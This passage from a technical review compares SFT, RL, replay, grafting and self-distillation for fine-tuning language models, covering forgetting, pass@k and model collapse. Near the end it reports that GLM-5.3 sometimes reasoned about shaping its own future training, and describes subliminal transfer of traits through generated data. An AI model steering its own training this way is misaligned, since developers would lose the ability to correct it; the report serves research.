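$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

Shenfeld and colleagues first studied forgetting in a toy problem that they could train to completion hundreds of times. A small network learned to label handwritten digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy at recognising clothes. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse direction of the divergence explained 93%, while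 measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their measurements, though there could be other causes.

In the toy problem, suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives the even digits a total probability of 0.8, of which the label 0 has only 0.05. Training it always to answer 0 gives perfect accuracy but moves its distribution about 3.0 nats from where it began (taking the new distribution first in the divergence). Dropping the odd digits and keeping the even ones in their original proportions also gives perfect accuracy, but moves the distribution only $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ nats. When the researchers used SFT with labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting distribution, it forgot even less than with RL. Forgetting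 in this problem therefore depends more on the answers SFT copies than on SFT as a method.

The nearest distribution that is always right is the same $\pi_{\text{keep}}$ that rejection sampling produces. For any distribution $q$ that contains only right answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{keep}}) - \ln p,$$

where $p$ is the starting model's chance of being right. The last term is fixed, so the minimum is at $q = \pi_{\text{keep}}$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest solution the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency and guarantees nothing about a real model.

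RL also trains against wrong answers, which might have explained its benefit. To separate this from the effect of sampling from the current model, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions. RL that ignored wrong answers and trained only on fresh, correct samples behaved like ordinary RL. A method that used stored data to train against another model's wrong answers behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore came from sampling from the current model.

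### The starting model's own answers

Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the starting model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, and the model forgot a great deal. The argument above seems to imply that this would limit forgetting, because the distribution of these correct answers is the closest to the starting model's that is always right.

They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU), or using arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers (Countdown). They measured the average drop in performance across a maths benchmark, two safety tests and the two tasks not used for training. They compared RL (GRPO) with SFT on a larger model's correct answers and with Self-SFT, for which the starting model wrote five answers per prompt. The table gives the average drop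 for the two smallest models, in percentage points.

| Model and training task | SFT on the larger model's answers | Self-SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

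In half of these cases, the model forgot more after training on its own answers than after training on a much larger model's. RL caused almost no forgetting, and this was not because the model learned less. Llama 8B gained 60.4 points on Countdown with RL and 25.5 with SFT. On IFEval, it gained more with SFT (25.2 points, against 18.4 with RL), but it lost 27.8 points elsewhere, compared with 3.4 with RL. After SFT on Countdown, Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after RL it was 42.0%.

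Chen and colleagues then tested the variant that draws new samples from the current model at the start of each pass through the prompts. With two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, it matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on samples saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL. Removing RL's penalty for drifting or replacing GRPO with a simpler algorithm made little difference in most cases, although models learned less with the simpler algorithm.

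Self-generated answers are therefore not always on-policy. The model wrote all the answers in Self-SFT, but they don't stay on-policy once training begins. Suppose a model answers a question in two equally good ways, each half of the time. If it trains on fresh samples, the average update is zero, because the model already matches them. If its five stored samples happen to include the first answer four times, SFT pushes it towards an 80–20 split. With long answers, all five texts differ, and SFT pushes the model towards repeating them. This may be why stale samples do harm, although the experiments don't test this directly.

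The distinction also applies to older methods. STaR and ReST-EM draw new samples in every round but train the original model on them each time, so the answers come from a later model than the one being trained. RAFT trains the current model on its latest samples, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues found to work.

Their results also weaken the link between forgetting and KL divergence. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, partly because divergences on different tasks aren't comparable. Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a divergence of 3.0, while Llama 1B lost nothing after RL on Countdown with a divergence of 70.6. Within one task, the divergence reliably separates RL from both kinds of SFT but doesn't always rank the two kinds of SFT correctly. It seems to be a useful warning sign when a developer compares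 runs on the same task, but a poor predictor of how much a given model will forget.

### Why one mode and two modes give opposite results

Under the usual account of KL divergence, SFT should forget less than RL, because SFT minimises forward KL, which penalises omissions more heavily than reverse KL. Chen and colleagues use a simulation, in which a bell curve on a number line represents a set of behaviours, to explain why results contradict this account.

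The target has two peaks, or modes. The old mode, centred at −3, holds 75% of the probability and represents what the model could already do. The new mode, centred at 3.5, holds 25% and represents the new task. Training continues until the learner covers 90% of the new mode. Forgetting is the share of the old mode that the learner no longer covers.

In one version, the learner is a single bell curve that starts near the old mode and can reach the new mode only by losing overlap with the old one. The usual account holds in this case. Minimising the forward divergence stretches the curve across both modes and loses 0.64 of the overlap with the old mode, while minimising the reverse divergence loses 0.70.

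In the other version, the learner has two bell curves, one near the old mode and one at 0.5, some way short of the new mode. The forward divergence trains on data from the new mode alone, so nothing rewards keeping probability on the old mode. The second curve stretches, and then probability moves to it from the first, which lowers the old overlap by 0.12. The reverse divergence trains on the learner's own samples. It moves the second curve to the new mode and leaves the first almost unchanged.

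Chen and colleagues argue that the learner with two curves is closer to a real language model, which has more than one mode to begin with. This fits their experiments, but two curves on a line can only illustrate the idea. RL also began to cause forgetting in the simulation as the researchers moved the new mode further from the second curve. This limit matters here because a fact like Benedict's location may have no nearby behaviour to start from.

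### Gentler training and replay

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting, but it also limits how well the model learns the new task, so the trade-off between the two does not improve much. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate of Self-SFT to a tenth, the model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes over the data. The results in *RL's Razor*, which cover a wide range of settings, suggest the same conclusion.

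Replay, which mixes a few examples from earlier tasks into the data for the next one, works better. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in sequence, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. After each task, the model answered prompts from the earlier tasks and a scorer ranked the answers. They mixed the best ones with reference answers for the next task, then trained the model with ordinary SFT. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with a replay set 1% the size of the new data.

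| Training | Final accuracy over eight tasks | Average drop since learning each task |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | 55.0 | 13.9 |
| Replay of reference answers | 62.6 | 4.3 |
| Replay of own answers, scored by each task's metric | 65.5 | 2.3 |
| Replay of own answers, scored by the model's confidence | 65.1 | 2.1 |
| SFT with a penalty for drifting from a teacher copy | 61.2 | 1.0 |

The last method forgot the least, partly because it learned less. It scored 27.8 on meeting summaries, compared with 63.8 for replay of the model's own answers. Measuring only forgetting would have missed this.

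The advantage of the model's own answers shrinks with a larger replay set. At a replay size of 10%, reference answers gave a final accuracy of 66.1 and own answers 65.9, though own answers still halved the remaining drop, from 1.4 points to 0.65. At the same size, replaying the model's worst answers instead of its best raised the drop to 3.5 points, well above the 1.4 for reference answers. Because the model wrote both the good and the bad answers, this result supports the narrower conclusion that selection matters at least as much as the source, although the researchers present it as evidence that the benefit comes from the on-policy source.

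Scoring answers by the model's confidence is risky for this purpose. On one set of arithmetic problems, the model was often confidently wrong, and replaying its most confident answers left it with 59.6% accuracy, compared with 67.7% when the scorer used the answer key and 65.0% with reference answers. Scorers that check agreement between samples also gave wrong answers high scores when the model made consistent errors.

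### Learning on one checkpoint and applying the change to another

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) present the strongest challenge to on-policy training in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*. They argue that models learn something useful from SFT on off-policy data, and that the damage comes from how developers apply the resulting weight changes. Their simplest remedy is to run SFT, then move the weights only part of the way from their old values to the new ones. This improved results on both new and old tasks and erased the advantage of on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when shown a solution.

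Their full method, grafting, learns the change on an earlier version of the model, called the donor, and adds it to the finished one:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{post}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{donor-ft}} - \theta_{\text{donor}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is the finished model's weights, $\theta_{\text{donor-ft}}$ is the donor's weights after SFT, and $\lambda$ is a number up to 1 that scales the change. The optional mask $\mathcal{M}$ removes the small part of the change that would most disturb the finished model's outputs.

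Wu and colleagues use a two-part model to explain why an earlier donor helps. One part handles an old task and the other handles a new task. If the model sends a share $\varepsilon$ of the new task's data through the old part, training changes the old part $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as much as the new one. This ratio is 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Heavy training on the old task raises $\varepsilon$, because the model comes to treat every input as part of that task. A donor from before that training keeps the two tasks apart better. With OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions, the best donors came from before the end of pretraining.

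The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B in a skill, using 1,533 competition maths problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts, with solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. "Old" performance was accuracy on three other maths competitions, so it measures generalisation to related problems as much as retention. Only grafting clearly improved on the original model in both respects. With the 8-billion-parameter version, both grafting and partly applied SFT beat self-distillation.

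Another experiment trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, as in STaR. Grafting and SFT performed about equally well on new problems of the trained kind, but grafting scored about eight points higher on the other competitions. Both methods used the same samples, so the source of the answers can't explain the difference. A developer whose model generalises badly after training on its own samples may therefore be able to fix the problem by changing the training method, without new data.

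These results show that a model can learn from off-policy data without forgetting, in about a tenth of the training time of self-distillation. They don't show that grafting beats RL, since the comparisons were with SFT and self-distillation. RL would have had little to learn from on problems the model never solved. Grafting also needs a suitable earlier version of the model, which many developers don't release.

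### New facts

Almost everything so far in this section concerns skills. MMLU tests factual knowledge, but the RL and Self-SFT models trained only on answers they could already produce, so they mainly got better at using what they knew. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method teaches new facts. They invented 200 entities and 1,125 facts about them, and wrote each fact as a question and answer in eight phrasings. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on a mixture of these questions and the 1,533 maths solutions from their main experiment, then tested it on the facts in new phrasings.

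Grafting and SFT both taught the model nearly all the facts, but SFT made it worse at competition maths and grafting did not. Self-distillation also preserved the model's maths performance, but taught it fewer facts. It taught many more facts with the forward divergence than with the reverse. This fits with the reverse divergence working on answers the model already gives, which were unlikely to include these facts before training.

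For facts, being on-policy protected old abilities but reduced learning. For the skills in Chen and colleagues' experiments, RL usually protected old abilities without reducing learning. In the work on facts, the retention test covered only maths, which was also part of the training mixture. It therefore doesn't show whether learning about 200 invented entities confused the model about similar real ones. Kaplan and colleagues found this kind of interference, and snapshot regularisation reduced it. Nobody tested whether the grafted model would guess when asked about an invented entity that wasn't among the 200.

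### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

Learning theory offers another reason, unrelated to forgetting, why on-policy training might work better. If an expert makes no mistakes and the model can copy it exactly, no method can beat behaviour cloning in the worst case, and the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with their length. In practice, however, methods in which the model writes responses and a teacher gives feedback on them often do better. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to imperfect experts (*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*).

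In their model, the expert follows the ideal policy $\pi^*$ at each step with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise acts according to some noise distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

The student should match the perfect expert $\pi^*$, not the noisy version. If the student is trained only on finished demonstrations of $H$ steps, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in the worst case as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if the noise distribution is known exactly. A demonstration is free of noise with probability $(1-\eta)^H$. At a 1% error rate per step, that is 37% for 100 steps but about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. After a mistake, the demonstration continues from a position that a perfect expert might never have reached, so the rest of it may contain little about what to do on the right path.

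A student that writes its own text and asks the expert for the next step at each point avoids this build-up. The expert is still sometimes wrong, but one wrong suggestion doesn't spoil the text that the next suggestion continues. The number of rounds then grows at most as $H^2$, and under some further conditions it doesn't depend on length.

On-policy data isn't automatically clean, however, because sampling adds the student's own random errors to the text on which the teacher gives feedback. In one experiment, the task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, with every step written out. Behaviour cloning learned fastest with a clean teacher. With 20% noise, it learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation after more than a million interactions. Only the researchers' own variant succeeded, in which the student writes its most probable token at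 every step instead of sampling. On school maths problems with a very noisy teacher, one form of this variant made some progress, while every other method stayed at zero.

This theory probably doesn't explain the forgetting results. Shenfeld and colleagues filtered their maths and chemistry answers for correctness, and Chen and colleagues filtered all of theirs, yet SFT still caused far more forgetting than RL. The theory also doesn't describe the Benedict problem, where the demonstration is right but the student lacks the information behind it. It applies best to long chains of steps with occasional mistakes, such as proofs or code.

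A later result further limits the case for on-policy training. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) study a student trained to match its teacher, mistakes included, though it may be too small to do so perfectly. They prove that learning from the teacher's texts can be as efficient as learning from the student's, provided the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens are available at each step. If only the probability of the token actually written is available, the student's texts can even be the worse source, because they may never contain the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability.

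Liu and colleagues also show how standard on-policy losses can fail. Suppose a good student handles one rare situation badly and a poor student often reaches it. A learner that compares the two on the poor student's texts will prefer the poor student, and may then keep collecting texts that confirm its choice. The remedy is to give less weight to situations that the student under evaluation would rarely reach.

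Both theories assume that a developer can query the teacher token by token or see its probabilities. This is possible when the teacher is another language model, but not when it is a person who wrote a demonstration earlier, so neither guarantee carries over to ordinary human-written data.

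## What a model's own samples cannot supply

Training a model on its own fresh samples protects its old abilities partly because the samples are mostly what it would already write. This also limits what it can learn from them. Unless the model has a search tool or documents in its prompt, its samples add no facts from outside the model, so the only new information comes from the scorer.

### How much information a scorer adds

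A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and often far less. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the verdict on one sample carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A demonstration of the only right answer carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. As the right answer becomes less likely, the demonstration carries more information and the verdict carries less.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits in a demonstration | Average bits in one verdict | Chance of a right answer in 64 samples |
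|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.00002 | 0.006% |

If the model gives the correct answer, "Hubbard County", a probability of $10^{-6}$, only about one in 16,000 sets of 64 samples will include it. A developer who draws 64 samples for each of 1,000 questions like this would most likely keep none. An even chance of at least one correct answer takes about 693,000 samples per question. RL has the same problem, because a group of samples that all fail has no effect on the model.

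*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used SFT to make a target string more or less likely, then ran RL with a reward for producing it. Models that gave the string a negligible probability never learned to produce it.

Training a model on its own samples can sometimes teach it a skill it initially lacked, but not an isolated fact. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that training on problems a model can solve may transfer to harder ones it couldn't solve before.

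### Pass@k

Whether training on a model's own samples can extend its skills, or only makes its existing solutions more likely, has been in dispute since 2025. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected value over $N$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

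Pass@1 is average accuracy, while pass@k at a large $k$ measures how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ sampled answers was correct. The RL-trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.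 But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its starting model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL changes how often a model produces solutions it could already reach, and that training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

The crossover has held up fairly well, but there is less evidence that the starting model could already write every solution the RL model finds. To support that claim, Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of the RL model's solutions on only two problems. Some later replications are also small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

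### Replies to the sharpening view

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, a school maths competition that many of these papers use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, as judged by another language model. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after RL than before it at every $k$ up to 1,024.

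Guessing probably explains only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found the crossover in programming, where a program has almost no chance of passing every test by luck.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, offer a more direct counterexample. They turned an old puzzle game into programming problems in a language they had invented, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, and RL with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, and after this warm-up returned to the pass-or-fail reward. The model still solved under 1% of problems for about 450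 training steps before its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

This fits the information limit, because partial credit carries information even when every program fails. But it contradicts the view that RL can never go beyond what a model could already solve in a large number of attempts. (The 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000, but not necessarily zero.) On a second set of problems, about simulating bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

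Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reconcile many of these results. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. RL never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those and on problems with 15 to 20. For problems in an unfamiliar setting, RL worked only if simple examples from that setting had made up at least 1% of the relevant pretraining data, and it failed when they made up 0.1%.

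Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better in two attempts after RL than its starting model did in sixteen, but Yue and colleagues usually needed more than sixteen attempts to see a crossover. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective. The resulting model solved every problem that the starting model or a GRPO-trained model solved, and three that neither did.

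### Demonstrations decide what RL can choose from

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show how much the demonstrations given before RL can matter. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic with two types of problem. In the first, the model applies a series of steps to a number, which suits working forward. In the second, it finds the starting number from the result, which suits working backward. They varied which method the demonstrations used, then ran RL on longer problems.

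| Method in the demonstrations | Accuracy after SFT, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after RL, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Either, chosen at random | About 80% | At least 95% |

The three models looked equally good before RL, but only the third had both methods available, and RL taught it which one to use for each problem. The researchers saw no new method emerge. Rewarding the model's own samples was very effective here, but only because someone had first supplied varied demonstrations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that RL taught models to combine skills when SFT had first taught them the individual skills.

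A small amount of outside data may be enough to extend what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They then ran SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, followed by RL, and repeated the process three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with RL alone.

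### Sharpening without outside information

Training a model on its own samples can improve it even without an outside scorer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how this is possible, though no such method can create information. A model can easily calculate the probability of a complete answer, but finding its most probable answer may take an impractical amount of search. Greedy decoding often misses that answer, because the most probable first token may lead to a less probable answer overall. The model can sample many answers and keep the one with the highest probability. With 50 samples, this often beat greedy decoding in tests of seven models on six tasks. Training on the kept answers then lets the model produce them directly. The researchers call this process sharpening.

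How many samples this takes depends on a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the starting model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 0.5 on 99% of prompts and $10^{-6}$ on the rest, the coefficient is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the rare 1%. (A most probable answer can be that improbable if it is long.) Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. RL that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer.

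Sharpening helps only when the model's most probable answer is a good one. On the Benedict question, it would turn varied wrong guesses into one confident wrong answer.

RL with an answer key seems to do more than sharpen the model's distribution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to reproduce the benefit of RL by sampling from a sharpened version of Qwen3-4B-Base, but on AIME problems this did no better than greedy decoding. They then had the base model write solutions, substituting the RL-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Forcing the solution to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own.

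The mixed method also solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. RL can therefore improve accuracy with less loss of diversity than usual, although running two models at once takes a lot of compute.

### New proofs

Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and at most 1,024 attempts, so they are a poor guide to what much larger systems can reach. The New York Times reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026) that on October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow notes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm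 for 3-SAT" (October 2026), Anthropic reports its own refutation and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

Nobody had written either proof before, so models can clearly produce important results that no person has shown them. This doesn't conflict with the information limit, because a proof follows from definitions and axioms the model already has, and only the search for it was missing. A proof checker can also verify each attempt almost perfectly. By contrast, the fact that Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't follow from any information the model already has.

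The proofs don't settle the pass@k dispute, because they show what a whole system can do without showing which stage of training made it possible. They do show that little can be inferred from a worst-case theorem about particular mathematical problems, which need not be the worst case. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves such a theorem: with a reward for final answers alone, improving much on the starting model can take exponentially many scored samples.

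### Repeated training on generated text

A model can also lose variety when it trains on its own samples without selection. Suppose 1% of its answers take an unusual but valid form. A random set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no such answer, and a model that learns to match that set exactly will never write one again. Each round can remove more forms, and later rounds cannot restore them.

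Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by repeatedly training models on unfiltered generated data (recounted in Yi, Liu and colleagues, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, 2025). The models' output drifted away from the original data and became less varied.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they kept the real data and added each round's generated data to it, the models did not collapse. Estimating an average shows why. If each round replaces the data with an equal number of samples from the last estimate, every round adds the same amount of variance, and after ten rounds the total is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the samples from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the data and add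 $1/i^2$ as much variance as the first round did. The total is then only 1.55 times that of the first round after ten rounds, and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

A scorer adds information that the model's own samples lack. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without a filter, but when a filter removed poor images, they ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

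They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering pulls the estimate towards the value the scorer treats as correct. If that value is off by 0.3, an estimate with an initial error of 1.0 will improve, but one with an initial error of 0.1 will eventually get worse. A stricter filter changes only how fast this happens. Early gains from training on selected samples therefore don't guarantee that further rounds will help.

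A good scorer doesn't necessarily preserve variety either. Yi and colleagues cite an analysis by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) showing that repeatedly keeping the answers people prefer leads a model to produce only the highest-scoring ones. The loss of variety can be hard to see. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that some RL-trained models became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became less varied.

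### Traits that pass through the data

Text generated by a model can pass on traits that the text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. The lists never mentioned cats, but a second model fine-tuned on them sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and answered in a cat-loving style. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model.

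It is unclear how general the effect is. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, the method of training small added matrices, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the effect occurs in ordinary training, it matters most when a developer samples from a model under special instructions and then trains the model on those samples without the instructions. Checking the samples for factual errors would not reveal the effect if they were lists of numbers.

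A model that writes its own training data might also deliberately influence what it becomes. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about this without any prompting. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later, and factored this into its decision. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect goals they didn't want. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during RL.

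Højmark and Newman's examples come from ordinary evaluations, so they don't show that the reasoning changed any later model. Human-written demonstrations give a model less opportunity for this kind of influence because it doesn't choose the text.

### When human demonstrations are the better choice

The clearest case is a fact the model cannot work out, such as a company's new refund policy or an event after pretraining ended. Sampling will not reliably produce it, so someone has to put it into the training data or the prompt. As described earlier, writing it into demonstrations may make the model guess more on other questions and lose similar facts. If the facts change often, supplying a document when the model answers may be safer than training.

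Demonstrations also help with behaviour that the model never samples. This could be a method of solving a problem, as in the arithmetic experiment, or a habit such as replying that it can't see a customer's file. The demonstrations only have to make the behaviour common enough to appear among the samples being scored. If they raise its probability from one in a million to one in 20, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 samples will include it, and selection or RL can then make it more common. A stronger model can often write these examples more cheaply than people can. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have a stronger one to use, and must rely on people, tools and experiments, or much more search.

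Errors are hardest to notice when the model and the scorer share them. Suppose 80% of a model's answers repeat a common misconception, 20% are right, and the scorer rates the misconception higher. Best-of-16 will select the misconception almost every time, and more samples will make this more certain. The same thing happens when a model's reasoning contains false statements that the scorer never checks.

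A demonstration can correct a shared error only if its writer has checked the answer against an independent source, because people repeat misconceptions too. To look for such errors, a developer can ask experts to verify a random sample of the answers that the scorer accepted, then pay for new demonstrations only on the topics where the experts find mistakes.

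## Using the model itself to translate human demonstrations

A developer can train a model to copy a human demonstration, but can also have the model rewrite the demonstration or use it to score an answer that the model wrote without help. If a prompt contains both the question about Benedict and the answer "Hubbard County", almost any model can write its own sentence naming the county. Training on the model's output when it has the answer might keep the person's knowledge and drop the person's phrasing.

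### Rewriting the answers

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) takes the first approach. The model receives each prompt with its human answer and rewrites the answer in its own words. The developer then runs ordinary SFT on the rewritten answers. This should remove unfamiliar phrasing, but it leaves in unknown facts, which the model copies from its prompt into the new text, as Llama-2 did with retrieved documents in Lin and colleagues' experiment. As training changes the model, the rewritten answers also become less like what it would currently write, as do the stored samples in Self-SFT.

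### Scoring the model's unaided answers

Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation uses the demonstration only for scoring. One model plays two roles. The student gets the bare prompt, and the teacher gets the prompt plus the demonstration. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher goes through that answer and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token. It writes nothing.
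3. The loss measures the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and treats the teacher's as fixed.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) call their version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). They show the teacher the demonstration as an example and prompt it for "a response of your own, including the thinking process". The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. Snapshot regularisation also compares a model with a copy of itself, but on text from the demonstrations and without giving either one extra information.

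Suppose the student writes that Benedict is in Texas. At the position of "Texas", the teacher gives most of its probability to "Hubbard", so the update raises the student's probability of "Hubbard" even though the student never wrote it. With rejection sampling or RL, the student would learn nothing from this answer. The student can't learn "County" until it starts writing "Hubbard", so it learns the fact one token at a time.

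The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal here. Suppose that "Texas" and "Hubbard" are the only options, and that the student gives "Hubbard" a probability of $p = 10^{-6}$ while the teacher gives it $q = 0.9$. The gradient on the student's score for that token is

$$p - q \approx -0.9$$

for the forward divergence, and

$$p\left[\log\frac{p}{q} - \mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})\right] \approx -0.000016$$

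for the reverse. Both push the token up, but the reverse divergence does so about 56,000 times more weakly. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives both formulas and suggests that they may help explain why the forward direction worked better in some of its experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise set out their theory with the reverse divergence but got their best results with the forward one, as Wu and colleagues did when teaching new facts.

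### New facts and new skills

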